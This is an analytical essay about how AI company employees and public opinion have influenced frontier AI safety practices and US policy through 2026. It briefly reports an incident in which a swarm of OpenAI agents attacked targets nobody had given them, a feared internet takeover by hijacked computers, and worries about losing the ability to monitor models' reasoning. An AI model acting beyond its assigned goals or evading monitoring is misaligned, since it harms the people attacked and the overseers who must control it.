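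Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it. He says this is because many employees want to do the right thing, and because managers fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep talent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, since it credits his company with its competitors' good practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also suspects that some candidates may praise a practice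 to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Still, this kind of influence requires no protest or resignation, and advocates who talk to job-seekers could use it.

### What leaving and objecting cost

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares in the company had fully vested. He still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at a Stanford University event in November. He said he had kept them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026). AFP's reporter found him worn down by two months of media attention. Employees who leave also lose access to their company's models and meetings, so their knowledge goes out of date.

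Objecting internally is less risky at first than going to the press, but it can make whistleblowing more dangerous later if managers ignore the objection. Organisers who advise AI staff warned Alexander that an employee who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is easy to identify. They also told him that companies count how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it will probably reread it. The organisers refer employees to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice, before they complain or leak.

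### Two letters in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter known as "right to warn". Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reported their main complaints, which were that whistleblower protections were too weak for AI staff and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about risks including human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed.

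OpenAI had already conceded part of this. In May 2024, after Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing vested shares if they criticised the company, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. Former staff had supplied the story, but publicity forced the change. The signatories' other demands made less progress, and in late 2026 Alexander still listed whistleblower protection among the things AI staff might organise to win.

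In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and it would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill and did not change its position. The signatories had no votes or money to offer Newsom, and he vetoed the bill.

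### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The third version dropped that promise, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed this change among the reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included support for SB 53 (a California AI safety law), the delay of the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic gave something up by making these choices, but none of them replaces a commitment to stop.

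Competition best explains the change. Anthropic's safety commitments had helped it recruit staff, so if employees had reliable leverage, one would expect to see it there. Employees can cite a voluntary pledge in an argument, but the company can rewrite it without asking them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, in July 2026, employees of several AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. An early version had 1,171 signatures.

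The signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. thezvi thinks this helped the organisers collect so many names, as did the word "pacing", which avoided older quarrels over a pause, and the decision not to spell out the risk of extinction.

The statement is hard to call pressure from below because senior leaders signed it, including Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and had since moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that people at each company would learn that their counterparts elsewhere also saw a need for coordination, and would know that the others had learned it too.

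OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. All this happened within about a week of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's later pauses in training dealt with problems the attack had exposed, so the attack explains the pauses better than the signatures do. The statement itself probably made it safer for executives to talk about slowing down, since their staff and their rivals' staff had already done so.

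### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon's colleagues were already familiar with the views he posted. One Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on conversations with a dozen employees at several companies. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of those interviewed said that workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper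 safeguards existed.

Some also spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Connor Leahy, the American director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. Coxon's exit thus made speaking out less risky for those who stayed, at least for a while, because a company could hardly single out one employee for saying what many others were.

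That week Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Two people who attended said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognised safety standards for the industry. Several obstacles remained, including both companies' plans to go public and a fear that an agreement among competitors would break antitrust law.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

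On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models so that safety work could keep up. He ruled out a halt to training, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, independent specialists with the access of an employee, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
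2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei had repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point without naming him. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others was the first one, letting outsiders watch. Slowing down still depended on rivals and governments.

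Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. He said this had been a "primary topic" of OpenAI's discussions for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis also backed the effort. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this did not commit his company to anything.

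Amodei gave two reasons besides Coxon's resignation for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had already signed the July statement, and Coxon said the attack had also heightened his own worries before he left. The resignation and the essay therefore share a cause. The attack best explains why executives came to favour slowing down, while the resignation and the talk that followed probably explain why they said so that week, and why Altman matched a specific promise within hours or days.

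Executives moved much less on the substance of what worried staff wanted. Coxon said in November that Anthropic should refuse to pursue RSI. Amodei wrote that month that a pause was both infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first. He did announce the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, and a staff transfer that came closer to what employees had asked for. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than a hundred others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff concern may have contributed, and so may the wish to make September's statements credible just after a share sale, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each mattered.

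### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the industry after Coxon left. Balesni had posted that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans, and Wang that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

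OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company was looking for the source of a September article about its Astra model. The article described a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing such details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats.

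The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He says managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni was working with other companies to preserve that ability, and the researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

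OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, but it did not say what the breach was. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the three that the industry needed a commitment to keep models open to monitoring, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reported. Alexander thinks that the accusations now look false and that OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired people close to it. Wiblin thinks the reasons the three say they were given are weak and probably a pretext.

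Without OpenAI's evidence, an outsider can't settle which side is right. But the dismissals may discourage other employees even if the company acted in good faith. Korbak's job included cooperating with outside evaluators, and a colleague who reads his account can't tell which conversation with METR would get her fired. The three were also skilled and well known, and they had inside knowledge that outsiders badly wanted. This leverage didn't protect them, and OpenAI accused them of mishandling that knowledge.

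### David Robinson's resignation

At about the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In passages that thezvi quotes, he asked AI companies to run themselves like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science, before companies built much more capable systems, to make sure models behave well when nobody is watching them.

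Extinction was not Robinson's main concern, which made him harder to dismiss as an ideologue. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that safety practices from a year earlier were no longer enough. Robinson therefore persuaded at least one influential colleague, but that is much less than changing how the company hires or releases models.

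### The draft bill

A draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately in Washington leaked in the autumn. Wiblin, who analysed it closely, objected most to its rules for stopping a dangerous model. Only the commerce secretary could seek a halt to training, and only in a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. Any order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again.

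The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would have overridden most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. One clause listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose, but the leaked text did not connect it to the part that would have given it effect. States would therefore have kept that power under the leaked text, though Wiblin thought the drafters meant to take it away. He understood why Anthropic, after its fights with the Trump administration, did not want to give federal officials wide discretion. He would have let state attorneys general petition the court as well.

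Critics attacked the draft online. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he blamed poor communication. By 30 November his position had changed considerably. He wrote that any federal bill should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and proposed that regulators be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases. The leak and outside criticism best explain this change. Wiblin had urged Anthropic's staff to object too, and some may have done so privately, but most had little chance to object before the leak because the lobbying was private.

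### Have the companies kept their promise on evaluators?

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice was awkward because the two companies already had a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

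Anthropic's agreement with METR came closer to the promise. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations and announced terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out those terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 October, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

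| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements with four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six METR employees, with office space and company hardware | Short pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Models, code and data selected for each assessment; no access to Slack, the staff messaging service, and limits on whom evaluators may talk to |
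| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Apollo must accept some redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Whether the company follows its own safety rules | METR may report on the company's practices | None of the four assessments covers this |

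Apollo also may not publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

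METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a result that the company might have preferred to keep quiet. The evaluators estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By early December, Anthropic had kept most of its promise with one evaluator but had given others, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, much less, and OpenAI had made a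 start.

### The proposal that staff organise

Employees have had no way to enforce such promises. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage. Alexander came into contact with the organisers through his dispute over SURA, and he now recommends that staff borrow from the labour movement.

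He has in mind something looser than an official trade union. The National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organising at private companies, protects "concerted activity", which means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. The company may not fire them for belonging to such a group, talking to other members or planning demands. They don't need to win a ballot, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. An official union, which needs majority support in a secret ballot or the employer's recognition, could oblige the company to bargain in good faith, but it would have less freedom to campaign on matters beyond the workplace.

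That restriction to working conditions is the main legal difficulty. Alexander thinks that many safety demands would qualify, including whistleblower protection, audits, and safety team staffing. Demands about RSI would too, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs, and he expects this argument to appeal even to colleagues who don't worry about alignment. A strike over the general danger to humanity probably would not qualify, because the harm would not be specific to working conditions. Employees could still strike, but the company could fire them for it. Even in a protected strike, the company could hire replacements and keep them afterwards. The Act also excludes supervisors, which may rule out some of the senior researchers a company would least want to lose, and it doesn't cover staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

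The boldest part of the plan is an agreement between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers order researchers to build a looped transformer, a type of model that would be harder for people to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they agreed, neither company would need to fear that the other would get there first. The staff would, in effect, make the conditional pause that executives say they can't arrange themselves. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead, but Alexander hopes such a deal could become a template for the whole industry or for a treaty.

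American antitrust law gives workers more room for joint action than it gives companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Allen Bradley* (1945) that a union loses this exemption if it combines with employers to restrain competition. Alexander concedes that his example may be on the border of legality, especially if the chief executives quietly encouraged it. He would welcome a borderline case anyway, because AGI might arrive before the courts decide it and he expects any penalties to be weak. The employees who signed up would bear the legal risk, so they would need sound legal advice first.

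The plan also depends on the people with the most leverage using it. OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers in one day. Alexander argues that no company could withstand losing dozens of its best researchers at once. Most of those researchers work on capabilities, where pay and status discourage dissent. An organisation of mainly safety staff could embarrass a company but not halt a training run. Alexander urges employees to hurry, because he thinks recursive self-improvement could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

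## How public opinion becomes AI policy

A law binds every company in a country, including those whose employees raise no objections. Advocates who want one often start with public opinion, but passing and enforcing a law takes several steps. Enough people have to agree that AI needs stricter rules and care about it when they vote, and somebody has to organise them. Legislators then have to expect that doing nothing will hurt them more politically than fighting the industry. They have to pass a bill that a governor or president will sign, and an agency has to enforce it. Most Americans have told pollsters since at least 2023 that they favour caution, so efforts in the United States have usually failed at a later step.

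### Whether to address the public at all

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued for public advocacy in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made it possible to discuss AI risk and be taken seriously. She thought advocates were using only half the methods open to them. If voters wanted AI slowed, politicians would have a reason to resist the industry's lobbyists, and advocates could accept fewer compromises in the bills they backed. She expected public anger to help insiders too. Outside evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access to models, but a company trying to calm an angry public might be eager for an evaluation. Slow government procedures could also help. American agencies take more than three years on average to complete a full environmental impact assessment, and a similar delay would matter a great deal if dangerous AI was five years away.

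Elmore didn't think campaigners needed to draft legislation. Legislatures would do that through their usual bargaining, and the public's role was to make clear what a law should achieve. She therefore preferred the demand for a pause, which is hard to misread, to "regulate AI", which could mean almost anything. She also thought insiders confused the public, since most people don't expect someone who fears a technology to help build it. She worried most about partisanship. If Trump announced that he wanted to pause AI, his opponents might start to favour acceleration. But she expected AI to become partisan whatever advocates did.

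Richard Ngo came to favour openness because he worried about how outsiders saw the field. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he argued that AI safety advocates tend to gather power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns when giving out jobs and grants, and try to keep research and models from being released. Other people notice and resist, he wrote, for example through hostile press coverage and a movement to accelerate open-source AI. He expected these struggles to get harder as control over AI became more valuable and attracted people who were extremely good at winning it. He thought informing the public was much less likely to look like a grab for power.

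Ngo's argument is about how much resistance a strategy meets, and it gives no reason to think that persuaded voters will get a law passed. A reader who later reviewed the post raised a more damaging objection, that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two parties that almost any issue will divide them once it becomes important. Advocates would then have to trade off the issue's importance to voters against support from both parties, and Ngo's advice doesn't tell them how.

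*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans towards persuading officials and experts. A small audience makes it easier to keep AI out of party politics and to argue honestly. Most people ignore a remote danger until it has hurt someone, which may be too late, and lobbying officials is quicker than changing the minds of millions of voters. Governments deal with asteroids and biological weapons without popular demand, and President Biden's executive order on AI and the American controls on chip exports seem to have owed little to voters. The post concedes that climate activism has built a popular movement around a mostly future harm. The executive order is also a weak argument for bypassing voters, because Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office and suffered no visible political damage.

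### What voters say and how much they care

Three polls from 2025 show how broad the agreement was before the events of 2026. In June, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and half said "more concerned than excited", while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. In the autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% opposed ever developing superhuman AI or wanted it delayed until it was "proven safe and controllable".

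By October 2026 the agreement extended to more alarming statements. David Shor, a pollster who works for Democrats, reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even among respondents who had first heard about the risk posed by China. Shor's posts, as quoted by thezvi, give no sample size or full question wording, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Shor also said that AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime.

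Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports similar results. Among registered voters, 44% called AI "very important" to their vote, against 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. As Ngo's critic would expect, more supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than of Republican candidates (34%) called AI very important. But in both parties, more voters disliked than liked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, by 61% to 8% overall and by about three to one among Republicans.

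A person can tell a pollster that she wants AI slowed without giving anything up, so her answer doesn't show her representative whether she would vote against him over it. Suppose he won his seat by 52% to 48%, and 80% of his own voters favour an AI safety bill that he plans to block. If one in a hundred of those who favour it switch to his opponent, he falls to about 51.6% and keeps his seat. If one in ten switch, he falls to about 47.8% and loses it. A legislator can therefore ignore a poll showing a large majority for a bill if few of its supporters would change their vote over it.

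### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained who benefits from such indifference. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Those rules help decide who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters follow them, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Politicians had no electoral reason to master the subject, so they relied on people who already knew it, and much of the bargaining took place in informal committees where business was well represented. Journalists also tended to adopt the managers' description of the problem. Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry, so politicians had a reason to learn the details and to be seen opposing business, and managers lost much of their advantage.

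In most years, AI regulation looks like takeover law. The companies know far more than legislators about what their models can do, and an obscure definition or threshold in a bill may decide whether it binds anyone. Culpepper's account implies that an AI company can get most of what it wants without winning over the 80%, as long as their attention is on other issues.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a broader test of public influence on policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the federal government made each change within four years. They then estimated the separate effects of the views of middle-income citizens, the views of citizens at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of major interest groups. With each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects were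 0.03 for middle-income citizens, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, 0.76 for the affluent, and 0.56 for interest groups. Even when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

Critics accept the data but doubt that they show rule by the rich. Middle-income and affluent Americans wanted the same thing on most questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the statistical model behind the original finding could miss real influence by ordinary citizens. The model also explained only a small part of the variation in what government did.

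These criticisms matter less for AI, where the contest is mainly between a broad public and an organised industry. They don't overturn the finding that interest groups have independent influence and that change is hard even when large majorities support it. Gilens and Page also averaged over issues that received much public attention and issues that received little, so their results don't rule out Culpepper's claim that the public does better when it is paying attention.

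### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 polled well and had a determined sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, and majorities in both chambers of the legislature. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required the safety plans and whistleblower protections that AI company employees had supported, as well as yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down in an emergency. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

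In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 65% of Californians in favour of SB 1047 and 25% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against, but its question described a new state agency and fines for small start-ups that failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill and were reacting to the description they were given. A governor could see that opinion leaned towards the bill, but that a few sentences in a poll question could reverse it.

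Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where a model was used. His reasons may have been sincere, but his incentives also favored a veto. He couldn't run for governor again, and the companies that opposed the bill mattered greatly to the state's economy. Few voters anywhere would remember the bill, so public opinion wasn't enough to get it signed.

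Some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing, because the industry had fought a light law as though it were a strict one. They decided they might as well ask for a pause and try to get people to take the idea seriously. Later events partly support the case for moderation. Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It dropped the audits in SB 1047, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing. The public fight over SB 1047 probably made some law hard to avoid, and quieter negotiation then determined how weak that law would be.

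### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 the industry needed Congress to pass a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, so advocates had only to block it. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a similar one to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws that protect performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

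Hardly any voters were following the moratorium, so broad public attention can't explain its defeat. The pressure came from organised groups instead. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their states' powers, child-safety groups wanted to keep particular laws, and Nashville musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee statute. These groups already had senators' attention, and each could name something specific that the moratorium would take away. Advocates worried about extinction were a small part of this coalition and could not have assembled it with their arguments alone.

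The margin exaggerates how much the Senate agreed. The moratorium was going to lose once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote also created no new protection. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the industry's allies got part of what they wanted without going through Congress. A year later, the main dispute between the two sides' political funds was still whether a single set of federal rules should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

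### Money and votes in November 2026

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake raised a huge fund, punished candidates who favoured rules it disliked, and rewarded friends in both parties. Such a fund can succeed even in races where it doesn't spend, if legislators fear being targeted next. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the aim was to intimidate legislators out of taking any risk over AI safety.

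Public First set out to reduce such risks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's reporting just after the vote.

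| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary contest over Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were certain to win. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of that concerned Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. The writer Molly White, who runs a tracker of AI super PACs' spending, put their total for House and Senate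 seats at $79 million. This is well below the two networks' own combined totals, which probably include state races and other costs.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted when Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory also cost the group money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from his company's employees, and Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The primary had given OpenAI's employees something specific to object to, and the donation cancelled after their objections was nearly half of what Leading the Future spent in the whole cycle.

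The network's largest gamble in the general election failed. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points two years before. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost, though the network had backed each with over $500,000. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, had spent heavily against one of those two and against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost his seat.

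These defeats were not necessarily a verdict on AI, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and several Republicans backed by Public First lost too. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, but so did people who thought the economy was doing badly, and many voters must have belonged to both groups. Some of the winners did see the defeats as a verdict on AI. Bores said that an alliance with the worst of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign", according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

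Exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most important concern, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican. Voters could act on the issue more directly through ballot measures on data centres, where party loyalty mattered less, and 40 of 41 results went against the industry. However, those votes were about the buildings and their electricity and water, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would accept in a law on frontier models.

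For safety advocates, the more useful result may be who won seats in Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. Leading the Future's spending won it less reliable allies. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending.

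Passing a law remains much harder than winning seats. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that any AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever gets through. Advocates now need to get a proposal through Congress, while the industry has the easier task of blocking it, which was the advocates' task in 2025. A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. This could keep the issue in the news until Congress can legislate.

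### Quiet work inside governments

Advocates who work with officials say that focusing on voters overlooks where most AI policy gets made. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He began as a campaigner and brought an urgent message to every meeting. He now recommends finding out what an official is working on that month and helping with it, even if it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question about that risk.

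Whom advocates should lobby depends on the country's constitution. ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British parliamentarians, which makes sense where the government is drawn from parliament and backbenchers can force it to act. In France, Charbel thinks, two or three people around the president and ministers matter more than the whole legislature. He credits CeSIA with, among other things, questions on whistleblower protection and risk thresholds in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began, and part of a UNESCO draft on "red lines" for AI. These are modest changes to voluntary or unfinished texts. The moratorium that the outsiders demand would do far more if it passed, but he thinks they neglect less demanding measures, such as compulsory incident reporting, that have a real chance of passing.

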